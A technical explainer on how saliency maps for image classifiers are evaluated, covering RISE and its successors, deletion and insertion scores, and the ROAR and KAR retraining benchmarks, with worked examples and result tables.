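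They also fed the network images made up entirely of the replacement value. For most of the values they tried, the network confidently predicted some class. Pixels that look empty to a person can therefore act as evidence for a class, both at the end of a deletion curve and in the covered parts of a RISE mask.

Filling the gaps with realistic content causes another problem. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A correct map ranks the snow first, the test removes the snow, and a generative model fills the hole with more snow. The evidence is still in the image, so the correct map gets a bad score. They propose computing a fill image for each network, optimised so that the input to the network's last layer is zero. For a given degree of unfamiliarity, this removed more information than the standard fill values, but there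 was still a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar to the network.

RISE also passes a test that doesn't rely on removal scores and that Guided Backprop fails, which is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and check whether the saliency map changes. *GeoXplain*, which applies an adapted RISE to a weather-forecasting model, reports that the maps became nearly flat in all 15 trials (three forecasts, each with five sets of random weights). This is unsurprising because RISE uses only the model's outputs. The result rules out the worst kind of failure, a map that doesn't depend on the trained weights, but it doesn't show that RISE ranks the inputs correctly for a trained network.

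### Optimising the score directly

If a lower deletion score means a better explanation, one can skip the attribution method and search directly for the removal order with the lowest score, as Wang and Wang did. The score depends only on the order of the features, so every map that produces the same order gets the same score. An image cut into a 7 by 7 grid of patches has 49! possible orders (a 63-digit number). Wang and Wang prove that finding the best order is NP-hard, which means that no fast exact method is known.

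Their method, TRACE, uses simulated annealing. It starts with an order of the patches, repeatedly swaps two, and keeps the swap if the score improves. Early in the search it also accepts some swaps that worsen the score, which helps it escape poor solutions. To check how close TRACE comes to the optimum, Wang and Wang cut images into only 16 patches and tried every possible set of patches at each step. This gives a bound that no order can beat, and TRACE almost reached it.

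They then compared TRACE with eight attribution methods on six networks, using three kinds of fill for the removed patches. They scored each method by the area under the curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first, so higher is better. On ResNet-18 with zeros as the fill, TRACE scored 31.69, Grad-CAM 16.24 and RISE 14.52. Even a simple greedy search, which at each step removes the patch that lowers the output most, beat all the attribution methods. For 49 patches, this takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 model runs, fewer than the thousands that RISE normally uses.

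In the same table, Grad-CAM scored higher than RISE in 13 of the 18 combinations of network and fill, which weakens the 2018 ranking of RISE above Grad-CAM. RISE was ahead on VGG-16 with all three fills, in line with the 2018 result, and on AlexNet with two of them. On MobileNetV3 with zeros, RISE scored 10.0 and Grad-CAM 16.78. This isn't a failed replication, because the two studies differ in their networks, the size of the removed pieces and the exact score. But it does mean that RISE beats Grad-CAM on removal tests only in particular set-ups.

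The optimised orders also show that removing patches can lower the probability quickly by disrupting the network, not necessarily by removing the evidence for the class. Wang and Wang searched for the order that makes the probability fall fastest, then removed the supposedly least important patches first. The probability again fell quickly, so those patches were important too. The problem was worse with small patches, for which the optimised maps looked like noise. In a separate test, they removed patches at random and found that smaller patches made the probability fall faster for the same share of the image. Since the order was random, they attribute the difference almost entirely to unfamiliar input.

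They recommend removing patches instead of single pixels, and either removing the least important ones first or combining both orders. By their theorem, removing the least important first is the insertion test, so they prefer the score that Picard and colleagues distrust. The two papers examine different weaknesses. A few disruptive changes to an otherwise normal image can lower a deletion score, while an insertion score comes mostly from images that are abnormal as a whole. Neither weakness cancels the other, and good results on both scores are better evidence than a good result on one.

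Wang and Wang argue more generally that any score implies an ideal explanation, the one that maximises it, and that researchers should ask whether they want that explanation. If they do, they can compute it directly, without RISE. Otherwise, a better score is a doubtful reason to prefer one method to another.

The deletion score has nevertheless spread beyond images. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which attributes the answers of reasoning language models to parts of their input, uses it as one measure of faithfulness. The test replaces the highest-ranked input tokens (words or pieces of words) with an end-of-sequence marker in 20 steps, and after each step it measures the probability the model assigns to its original response. The marker serves the same purpose as the black pixels in the image test, so here too the altered input may be unlike the model's training data.

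### Noise, resolution and cost

Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE maps are sometimes noisy, especially when an image contains objects of different sizes. In their failure examples, the maps highlight the important features but also show scattered patches of high importance in the background. They attribute the noise partly to the limited number of masks. The mask grid probably contributes too, because a cell sized for a large object hides a small one along with much of its surroundings.

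In a rare direct measurement of this noise, *GeoXplain* reported that the correlation between maps made from independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to about 0.68 with 1,024. The full set of diagnostics covered only nine variants of the forecasting task and used a modified RISE with a blurred fill and a grid of 18 by 36 cells, so the figures may not carry over to photographs.

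The two figures do fit a simple model of sampling noise. Suppose each map is the true map plus independent noise whose variance shrinks in proportion to the number of masks $N$. If $s$ is the variance of the true map and $v/N$ that of the noise, the correlation between two maps is

$$r = \frac{s}{s + v/N}$$

A correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks means the true map has about 2.1 times the variance of the noise. With 32 masks, the ratio is 32 times smaller, or 0.066, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.06, which matches the observed value. The formula also predicts correlations of about 0.89 at 4,000 masks and 0.94 at 8,000. By this estimate, about a third of the variation in a map made from 1,024 masks is noise. A user can't tell from one map which variation is noise, but making a second map with new masks is an easy way to find out.

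A finer grid could show smaller details, but it needs more masks. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, used 5,000 masks on a grid of 16 by 16 cells for most of their pictures. When they switched to 30 by 30 cells, the maps had more speckles. They chose the settings by eye, as a compromise between computing time and appearance.

RISE is slow because it runs the model once for each mask. With 5,000 masks, explaining a single image took about 70 seconds with the object detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN on one data-centre graphics card of the time, or 14 and 34 milliseconds per masked copy. Explaining 5,000 test images with 4,000 masks each, as a benchmark might require, takes 20 million runs of the model. Grad-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass per image.

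The amount of computation and the choice of fill are both bigger problems in pathology, where a single scanned slide can contain billions of pixels. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, list the thousands of forward passes per slide as a main practical obstacle to methods like RISE. They add that a black or single-coloured patch doesn't look like real tissue, and that the resulting artefacts distort the attribution.

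### RISE as a control in industrial inspection

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) used RISE to find out why some networks seem easier to explain than others. They trained four networks on wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon wafer passed or failed testing. The networks had to recognise nine patterns, such as a ring of failures at the edge. They paired each network with an explanation method suited to its design: Grad-CAM for three, and Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer. Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each image patch contributes to the result.

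The deletion scores from these methods differed widely, and the vision transformer did best. This could mean that its decisions are easier to explain, or only that Attention Rollout is a better method than Grad-CAM. To find out which, Jia and colleagues applied RISE to all four networks, with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. They later repeated the comparison on MVTec AD, a set of industrial product photographs, where the networks had to tell defective items from good ones. The table gives the deletion scores (lower is better).

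| Network | Wafers: paired method | Wafers: RISE | MVTec AD: paired method | MVTec AD: RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

On the wafer maps, RISE nearly removed the differences between the networks and beat every paired method. Jia and colleagues conclude that the original gap between the networks came from the explanation methods. Their test of removing pixels in random order supports this. It scored 0.498 on ResNet18 and 0.508 on DenseNet121, so Grad-CAM was barely better than random removal on the first and worse on the second.

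The size of RISE's lead is less certain, because the test replaced pixels with zeros, as RISE does. Zeros are less artificial here than in photographs, since zero represents the background on a wafer map. But when Jia and colleagues repeated the test with blurring, the order of the paired methods changed completely. The ResNet18 came first with 0.559, and the vision transformer fell in the ranking with 0.693. They did not rerun RISE with blurring, so its lead on the wafer maps has been shown with only one kind of fill.

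On MVTec AD, RISE did much worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks where it was tested. Finer grids brought no consistent improvement. On the vision transformer, the score went from 0.656 to 0.989 with a 16 by 16 grid and 0.914 with a 32 by 32 grid. Those runs used 50 images instead of the original 200. Jia and colleagues did not test other numbers of masks, so having too few masks may have hidden any benefit of the finer grids.

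Jia and colleagues suggest that the networks' earlier training on ImageNet made their internal representations less alike. That might explain why the RISE scores vary between networks, but not why they are so high. The task itself may be responsible. All the test images showed defective items, and a covered patch may look like a defect. If so, the network would keep classifying the image as defective however much of it RISE covered, the outputs would hardly vary between masks, and the map would be mostly noise. Nobody has tested this explanation on these networks.

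On the ResNet18, RISE scored worse than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.886 against 0.413, where lower is better) but better on insertion (0.905 against 0.846, where higher is better). Jia and colleagues also tested agreement with human judgement by measuring how well each map overlapped with the outlines of the real defects. Of the paired methods, the vision transformer's had the best overlap but the worst deletion score. These three common tests disagree about the same maps, though the study covers only one training run per network on this collection.

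### Successors

Later methods keep RISE's idea of weighting masks by the model's output but change one of its parts. D-RISE, by Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, changes which output is used, so that the method suits object detectors. A detector proposes many boxes, each with a position, a list of class probabilities and, in some detectors, an "objectness" score for whether the box contains anything, so there is no single probability to weight the masks by. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that ordinary RISE can be adapted to detectors but mainly explains an object's class, not its location.

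D-RISE therefore weights each mask by how well the detector can still find the original object. It compares the target detection $t$ with every proposal $j$ that the detector makes for the masked image:

$$s(t, j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \cos(P_t, P_j) \cdot O_j$$

The first factor is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. The second measures the similarity of their class probabilities, and the third is the proposal's objectness. The mask's weight is the highest value of $s$ among all the proposals. If the best proposal has an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5, the weight is 0.36. Because the factors are multiplied, a proposal in the wrong place gets a low $s$ even if its class is right.

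D-RISE's target can be any box and label, including those for an object the detector missed, so it can show which parts of the image favour detecting that object. The same masked runs can be used to explain every detection in the image. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues found that detectors often use evidence outside the box, such as ski poles for detecting skis or a tap for locating a sink.

Transformer Input Sampling, by Englebert and colleagues, differs from RISE in that it removes features by leaving out some of a vision transformer's tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that encodes an image patch and its position. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so the method needs no replacement value for the ones it leaves out. Each run keeps 98 of the 196 tokens, which makes it faster than a run on the full image.

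Englebert and colleagues also replace RISE's random masks with masks built from the network's activations. They collect activations from all layers, group similar patterns into 1,024 clusters, and turn each cluster into a mask that keeps the tokens where its pattern is strongest. A token's score is the average output over the masks that keep it. Dividing by the actual number of those masks corrects for some tokens appearing more often than others. In tests on 5,000 ImageNet images, with deletion and insertion scores computed using four different fills, they report better results than existing methods for transformers. They used 1,024 masks, compared with 4,000 for RISE, and found that as few as 128 gave good results.

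Transformer Input Sampling achieves these gains but loses RISE's main advantage. It has to read the network's activations and control its tokens, so it cannot explain a model that is available only through an interface. Leaving out half the tokens avoids strange pixels, but the input is still unusual because a standard vision transformer always receives all the tokens during training.

The version of RISE in *GeoXplain* changes the fill and the averaging, and it still needs only inputs and outputs. Covered regions of the weather map fade into a smoothed copy of the same field, since a temperature of zero would be meaningless as a sign of missing data. For each location, the method then fits a straight line that relates the forecast to the mask value there, and uses the slope as the attribution:

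$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k (S_k - \bar{S})(M_{k,i} - \bar{M}_i)}{\sum_k (M_{k,i} - \bar{M}_i)^2}$$

Here $S_k$ is the forecast under mask $k$, $M_{k,i}$ is the mask's value at location $i$, and the bars denote averages over all masks. Subtracting the averages removes the constant that ordinary RISE adds to every score. This matters more for a forecast than for a class probability, because a quantity such as temperature may have a large average value unrelated to the masks.

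## How does ROAR test attributions, and what did it find?

Unlike the deletion and insertion tests, ROAR trains a new network on the damaged images. Because this network is trained on images containing the replacement colour, any accuracy it loses should come mainly from the missing evidence. *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, a 2018 workshop paper by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, first ran the test on ImageNet alone. The full study, which they presented at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, added two smaller photograph datasets.

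### The procedure

ROAR scores a method's rankings over a whole collection of images, not one map at a time. For a single attribution method, the steps are:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use the method to explain that network's output for every training and test image. The output explained is the logit of the class the network predicts.
3. Rank the pixels of each image from the highest attribution to the lowest.
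4. Replace the top 10% of pixels in every image with the channel mean, a fixed colour made from the average red, green and blue values of a sample of images. Make four more copies of the collection in the same way, replacing the top 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
5. For each copy, train a new network of the same design from random initial weights, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
6. Repeat step 5 until there are five trained networks for each copy, and average their accuracies.

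Let $A(g, t)$ be the average accuracy of networks retrained after removing the fraction $t$ of pixels that method $g$ ranks highest. At a given $t$, the method with the lowest $A(g, t)$ is the best, because the pixels it ranks highest were the most useful to the retrained networks. Nobody knows how far accuracy should fall, so a single value means little, and Hooker and colleagues compare methods only at the same $t$.

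They also run two controls that ignore the trained network. One is the random ranking, and a method beats it if

$$A(g, t) < A(\text{random}, t)$$

The other is a Sobel filter, a fixed formula from the 1960s that measures how sharply brightness changes around each pixel, so it ranks edges first. An attribution method has access to the trained network, so it should beat both.

ROAR resembles recursive feature elimination, an older technique that repeatedly trains a model and drops the least useful features. Hooker and colleagues point out that recursive elimination is itself a way to find important features, while ROAR compares existing ways of finding them. They add that removing one pixel at a time would require far too many training runs for images. ROAR ranks the pixels only once, using the first network.

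### The case for retraining

To test ROAR where the right answer is known, Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features, of which only four contain information about the class:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Here $z$ is a random number, and the class $y$ depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $a$ is zero except in its first four entries, so $z$ affects only the first four features. The second random number, $\eta$, is a distractor that is unrelated to the class but affects all 16 features, in proportions set by the vector $d$. It is typically about ten times as strong as the signal. The last term, $\varepsilon$, adds a little noise.

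They fitted a linear model by least squares and tried three rankings: the correct one, a random one and the correct one reversed. The reversed ranking is the worst possible because it removes the 12 uninformative features, out of 16, first. Accuracy should therefore not fall until 75% of the features are gone, and ROAR showed this. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly from the start, so the worst possible ranking looked reasonable.

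A smaller example shows how removing uninformative features can hurt a fixed model. Suppose the three features are $2z + 10\eta$, $z + 10\eta$ and $10\eta$. A model that subtracts half of the third feature from half of the first gets exactly $z$, so it is always right. (Least squares gives almost these weights if each feature has a little noise of its own.) If the third feature is then replaced with its mean, which is zero, the model's output becomes $z + 5\eta$, and its sign matches that of $z$ only about 56% of the time. A new model trained on the two remaining features can subtract the second from the first to get $z$, which restores perfect accuracy.

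The third feature contains no information about the class by itself, but the first model used it to cancel the distractor. Whether a test should count it as important depends on whether the question is about that model or about the data.

The evidence from real photographs comes from the ImageNet experiment described earlier, which removed a random 90% of the pixels. Retraining raised accuracy from 0.5% to 63.53%, recovering 63 of the 76 points lost. In the 2018 version, Hooker and colleagues removed 99% of the pixels, leaving about 500 in a 224 by 224 image. Retrained networks still classified 45.40% of the test images correctly.

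Hooker and colleagues also tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop with and without retraining. Without retraining, removing the pixels that these methods ranked highest made accuracy fall steeply, which made the rankings look good. After retraining, most of that fall disappeared, and the methods did worse than random removal. The same thing had happened with the artificial data, where the worst possible ranking looked good only without retraining.

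The artificial data also revealed a limitation of ROAR. If several features duplicate one another, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, which is one reason to measure accuracy at several levels of removal.

### The size of the study

The main experiment used ResNet-50 networks and three photograph datasets: ImageNet (1.28 million training images), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). On unmodified images, the networks reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food-101.

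Hooker and colleagues used the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop as base methods. They combined each with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in turn, using 15 noisy copies of each image, and also squared each base method's attributions without adding noise. They count 18 estimators, but the base methods and their variants come to 15, or 17 with the two controls.

Each estimator needed ten modified versions of each collection, five for ROAR and five for keep-and-retrain (KAR), the reverse test. The number of modified datasets is therefore

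$$18 \times 10 \times 3 = 540$$

Training five networks for each dataset implies 2,700 training runs, 900 of them on ImageNet. The 2018 version trained each ImageNet network for 90 passes through the data. At that rate, the 900 runs would process about 104 billion images, counting repeats. To add one new method to the ImageNet comparison, without KAR, a researcher would have to train 25 networks.

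Producing the maps also takes a lot of computation, because ROAR needs one for every training image. Integrated Gradients used 25 gradient steps per map, so combining it with 15 noisy copies takes 375 gradient computations per image, or about 500 million for all of ImageNet. RISE would need much more computation. With the 8,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used for ResNet50, explaining every ImageNet image would take about 10.6 billion runs of the network. The 25 trainings would process an image only 2.9 billion times, although each time takes more computation because it includes a backward pass.

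Hooker and colleagues chose methods that had public code and clear instructions and were easy to apply to a ResNet-50. They cite RISE only for its deletion score, an earlier removal test. They also warn against generalizing the results for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop to other methods of the same type.

### Results with 90% of the pixels removed

The table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, after removing the 90% of pixels that each method ranked highest and retraining. Lower is better, except in the first row, which is for clean images.

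| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad on gradients | 70.10 | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
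| VarGrad on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

All three base methods did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets, by 3 to 7 points on ImageNet and 18 to 22 points on Birdsnap. They also did worse than the Sobel filter, which itself did worse than random. Applying ordinary SmoothGrad to the gradient made its results worse, although SmoothGrad takes 15 times as much computation and people often prefer its cleaner-looking maps. When SmoothGrad chose 90% of the pixels in the Food-101 photographs for removal, the retrained networks were only 1.4 points less accurate than on clean images.

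SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than every other method. They beat the random baseline at every level of removal on every dataset, whichever base method they were combined with, but the size of their lead varied. With 10% of the pixels removed, SmoothGrad-Squared applied to gradients beat random by 17 points on Birdsnap, but by only 3.3 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on Food-101. On ImageNet and Food-101, most of the lead appears when at least half of the pixels are removed.

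The best base method to combine with SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad also depended on the dataset. With 90% of pixels removed, plain gradients gave the best results on ImageNet and Food-101. Guided Backprop gave the best results on Birdsnap, where accuracy fell to 5.2% with either combination. Guided Backprop alone was one of the weakest methods at this level.

Hooker and colleagues observe that the two successful methods are closely related. For any set of numbers, the mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean:

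$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \mathrm{Var}(g) + (\mathbb{E}[g])^2$$

For each pixel, SmoothGrad-Squared returns the mean of the squared gradients across the noisy copies, and VarGrad returns the variance of the gradients. These differ only by the square of the average gradient, which was small for many images, so the two methods' results are closer to one finding than to two independent ones. Removing the pixels that either method ranked highest also tended to remove whole objects, while the pixels removed under the other methods were scattered over the image.

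The differences between the winning methods are too small to rank them. In the 2018 version, which trained three networks per dataset, Hooker and colleagues report 10.78% ± 7.85 for SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients with 90% removed. The final ImageNet figures, 11.09% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% for VarGrad, differ by far less than that spread. The spread doesn't undermine the main result, because both figures are more than 50 points below the random ranking.

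### The other levels of removal

In the 2019 paper's full results, the base methods did worse than random in 42 of 45 comparisons (three methods, three datasets and five levels of removal), although its text says they did worse on all datasets and at all levels. The three exceptions are all Guided Backprop with 10% of the pixels removed. Retrained accuracy in those cases was 72.29% against 72.65% for random on ImageNet, 58.47% against 60.11% on Birdsnap, and 80.06% against 80.66% on Food-101.

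These leads are small but probably not just noise. Keeping a random 90% of the pixels is the same as removing a random 10%, and the study ran both, so the difference between the two results gives an estimate of the noise. On ImageNet the results were 72.69% and 72.65%, and equivalent pairs at the other four levels agreed to within 0.08 points. Guided Backprop's lead there is 0.36 points. On Birdsnap the pair for 10% removal differed by 0.19 points, and the lead is 1.64 points. These exceptions matter to anyone who uses a map mainly to find the few most important pixels.

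The comparison with the Sobel filter has more exceptions. The text describes the base methods as on par with the filter or worse, but they beat it in nine of the 45 comparisons, by up to 1.7 points. Guided Backprop accounts for eight of the nine.

Guided Backprop also illustrates why a single level of removal can mislead:

| Share of pixels removed from ImageNet | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
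| Random | 72.65 | 71.02 | 69.13 | 67.06 | 63.53 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 72.22 | 70.97 | 70.72 | 66.75 |
| Guided Backprop | 72.29 | 71.91 | 71.18 | 71.48 | 70.38 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 69.24 | 57.48 | 39.23 | 30.13 | 10.41 |

It is the best of the three base methods at 10% and 30%, and the worst at 90%. A reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper suggested using the area under each curve so that ROAR would give one number per method, but acknowledged that this would hide some detail. For example, it would hide the change of order in this table.

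On Birdsnap, retrained accuracy for Guided Backprop fell from 58.47% with 10% of the pixels removed to 55.47% with 50% removed, then rose to 59.76% with 90% removed. The pixels left after 90% removal are a subset of those left after the smaller removals, so their values cannot contain more information about the class. Either the new networks learned more easily from the sparser images, or the pattern of removed pixels itself contained information.

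The fall from clean accuracy is also a poor measure on ImageNet. The highest accuracy on any modified version of ImageNet was 73.96%, 2.7 points below the clean figure, although that version had lost only the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared ranked lowest. On Food-101 the best modified version came within half a point of the clean accuracy, and on Birdsnap one version equalled it. Some of the loss on ImageNet therefore seems to occur whichever pixels are removed. Comparing a method with the random ranking when the same share of pixels is removed avoids this problem, because this loss affects both equally.

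### Squaring and averaging

Unlike the plain gradient, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients and averages them over noisy copies of the image. The 2018 version tested each change separately. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. The random ranking scored 63.70%.

| | Gradients not squared | Gradients squared |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient map | 67.76 | 62.31 |
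| Average over 15 noisy copies | 70.29 | 10.79 |

Squaring the gradient improved its score by 5.45 points, enough to put it slightly ahead of random. Averaging alone made the score 2.5 points worse. Squaring and averaging together improved it by 57 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects. Squaring also improved Guided Backprop by 8.43 points, and in the full study the squared versions of all three base methods slightly outperformed random.

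Squaring the scores in a single map removes their signs but keeps the order of their magnitudes, so it ranks pixels by absolute value. Hooker and colleagues suggest that a pixel with a strongly negative score may matter as much as one with a strongly positive score.

With several noisy copies, squaring has a larger effect because it happens before the averaging. Suppose one pixel's gradient in four copies is 3, −3, 3 and −3, while another's is 1 in every copy. SmoothGrad gives the first pixel a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 9 and 0. The output is very sensitive to the first pixel but in no consistent direction, so SmoothGrad ranks it below the second pixel, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank it above. This explains why the rankings differ, but not why those from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad lead to so much lower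 retrained accuracy. Hooker and colleagues leave that question open.

### Keeping the top pixels instead

KAR keeps the highest-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with the channel mean and trains new networks. Here higher accuracy is better, because a good ranking should keep the pixels most useful for recognising the class.

Hooker and colleagues found that KAR separated the methods poorly. In the 2018 ImageNet results, the largest gap between two methods was 7.08 points, when the networks saw only the top 10% of pixels. The largest gap in ROAR was 59.6 points. They concluded that it is easier to choose pixels that preserve accuracy than pixels whose removal destroys it. This fits the experiment with random pixels. If a random 10% of an image is enough for over 63% accuracy, even a poor ranking will keep much useful evidence.

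The later results on the smaller datasets are less one-sided. When the networks saw only the top 10% of pixels, the methods differed by 17.6 points on Birdsnap and 16.2 points on Food-101. Those gaps are much smaller than the ROAR gaps of 60 and 75 points, but still large.

KAR also ranks the methods very differently. The next table gives accuracy on Birdsnap after retraining on only 10% of the pixels, either those a method ranked highest (KAR) or those it ranked lowest (ROAR with 90% removed).

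| Ranking | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Bottom 10% kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad on gradients | 64.64 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 55.32 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 55.03 | 9.23 |

In the first column, every method easily beats random, and SmoothGrad does best despite being one of the worst in ROAR. ROAR therefore supports the claim that common attribution methods are no better than random, but KAR does not support it on this collection. Integrated Gradients chose a top 10% that was far more useful than a random 10%, but it does poorly in ROAR because its bottom 10% was almost as useful as its top 10%.

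Keeping only the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank highest gives fairly high accuracy, and keeping only those they rank lowest gives very low accuracy, as one would expect from a good method. But neither finds the most useful 10% of pixels, and on ImageNet their top 10% can be no better than a random 10%. With that share of ImageNet pixels kept, SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients scored 63.25% and random selection scored 63.60%. Someone who wants a small set of pixels that is enough to recognise the class would choose a different method from someone who wants all the pixels that carry evidence.

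### Reception and later use

According to the acceptance note for Hooker and colleagues' paper, the reviewers discussed it "extensively and controversially". One reviewer objected that ROAR had mostly produced negative results and that, apart from the two winners, the methods scored so close together that it was unclear whether they were equally poor or the test could not separate them. The results support part of this objection. With 90% of the pixels removed, the three base methods were within 3.6 points of each other on ImageNet, 4.2 on Birdsnap and 5.2 on Food-101, although they work in quite different ways.

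Two reviewers of Hooker and colleagues' paper also asked for a coarse method such as Grad-CAM, since all the methods tested score each pixel separately. One of them also wanted a comparison with the RISE paper's deletion test, which would need no extra training. The published paper compares retraining with a deletion test on the original network, but only for the base methods and the random ranking. It includes no coarse method, so it doesn't show how Grad-CAM or RISE would have scored.

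Later researchers often reduced the computation by using smaller datasets. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, ran ROAR on Birdsnap and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they used only a removal test without retraining. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so one pass through it covers about 1,250 times fewer pixels than a pass through ImageNet at the usual image size.

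Khakzar and colleagues' method, PruneGrad, switches off the units that contribute least to the network's output for a given image, then computes the gradient of the reduced network. They report that it beat the other gradient-based methods they tested on ROAR. They also used ROAR to guide the method's design by testing how many units to switch off, which they could not judge by looking at the maps. With no units switched off, the method is the plain gradient, and removing the pixels it ranked highest had little effect on accuracy after retraining. Switching off more units improved the result up to a point, but switching off 95% made it worse.

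In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli developed DiffROAR, a variant of ROAR, and used it on four image-classification benchmarks to test the common assumption that the pixels with the largest gradients are the most relevant to the task. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) examined ROAR itself and warned against using its scores indiscriminately.

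## Does a ROAR score describe the original model or the data?

A saliency map explains one trained network, but a ROAR score comes from new networks, which may rely on other features. A reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper therefore objected that ROAR doesn't test whether a map is faithful to the original model. The reviewer's example was a set of handwritten digits with decoy pixels in the corners that also identify the class. If the original network uses only the corners, a faithful map marks them. ROAR then removes those pixels, and the new networks use the digits instead. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

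### An example with a duplicate feature

Suppose each input has four features, A, B, C and D, each either −1 or 1. A and D are always equal, and either one determines which of two equally common classes the input belongs to. B and C are set by coin flips. The original model uses only A and is always right.

A faithful attribution method assigns all the importance to A, so ROAR replaces A with its mean, which is zero. The original model's accuracy then falls to chance, 50%, but a new model trained on the modified data learns to use D and reaches 100% accuracy.

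The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for several orders of removal. The last row is the average over all possible orders.

| Order of removal | Original model, 25% removed | Retrained, 25% removed | Retrained, 50% removed | Retrained, 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| D, B, C, A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B, C, A, D | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A, D, B, C | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
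| Random | 87.5 | 100 | 91.7 | 75 |

The first order correctly puts A at the top. The second puts D at the top, although the model ignores D, and the third starts with the two features that carry no information. ROAR gives all three orders the same scores. The fourth order scores much better than the first, but the two differ only in where they put D. The model ignores B, C and D equally, so neither position for D describes the model more accurately.

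### The replies from ROAR's authors

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks they score are different from the network the maps explain, although the architecture is the same. They defend the test by considering what each possible result would mean.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* argues that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If the original network's answers had depended only on the remaining pixels, a new network could in principle reproduce those answers from the damaged images and lose no accuracy. So a large fall means either that training missed a solution or that the original network relied on something that was removed. But this argument applies to the removed pixels as a group. Removing A and D together lowers retrained accuracy to 50%, which shows that the model used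 at least one of them, but not which.

If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed inputs may have been useless to the model. Hooker and colleagues also count inputs as useless if the model cannot use their information, such as a non-linear pattern given to a linear model. The retrained model has the same limitation, so ROAR handles this case correctly. It doesn't handle cases where one network happened to learn to rely on one input when the same kind of model could have used another, as with A and D in the example.

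The other explanation for a flat curve is redundancy, so Hooker and colleagues measure at several levels of removal and expect a sharp drop once the last copy of the information is gone. This works if the ranking puts the copies close together. But in the order A, B, C, D, the drop comes only when nothing is left, as it does in the order B, C, A, D, so we cannot use the curve to tell a correct first choice from a useless one. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy, as the random removals on ImageNet showed.

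ROAR also compares every method with a random ranking, which is affected by the same redundancy. But a random order sometimes removes both copies early. In the table, it beats the order A, B, C, D at 50% and 75% removal. A ranking can therefore lose to random even if it correctly identifies the only feature the model uses. The poor ROAR results for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop do not by themselves prove that those maps misdescribe the network.

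### The decision-stump exception

Hooker and colleagues concede one such case in their appendix, that of a decision stump, which classifies by testing a single feature. They write that if some features are redundant, a random ranking can appear to do better than the best possible ranking.

The model in the example is a decision stump, and the result depends on how ties are broken. If a faithful method orders B, C and D at random, its retrained accuracy averages 83.3% at 50% removal and 66.7% at 75%, which is a better result than a random ranking gets. If the method ranks D last, the random ranking does better. A faithful method would rank D last without any ties if the model made slight use of B and C but none of D.

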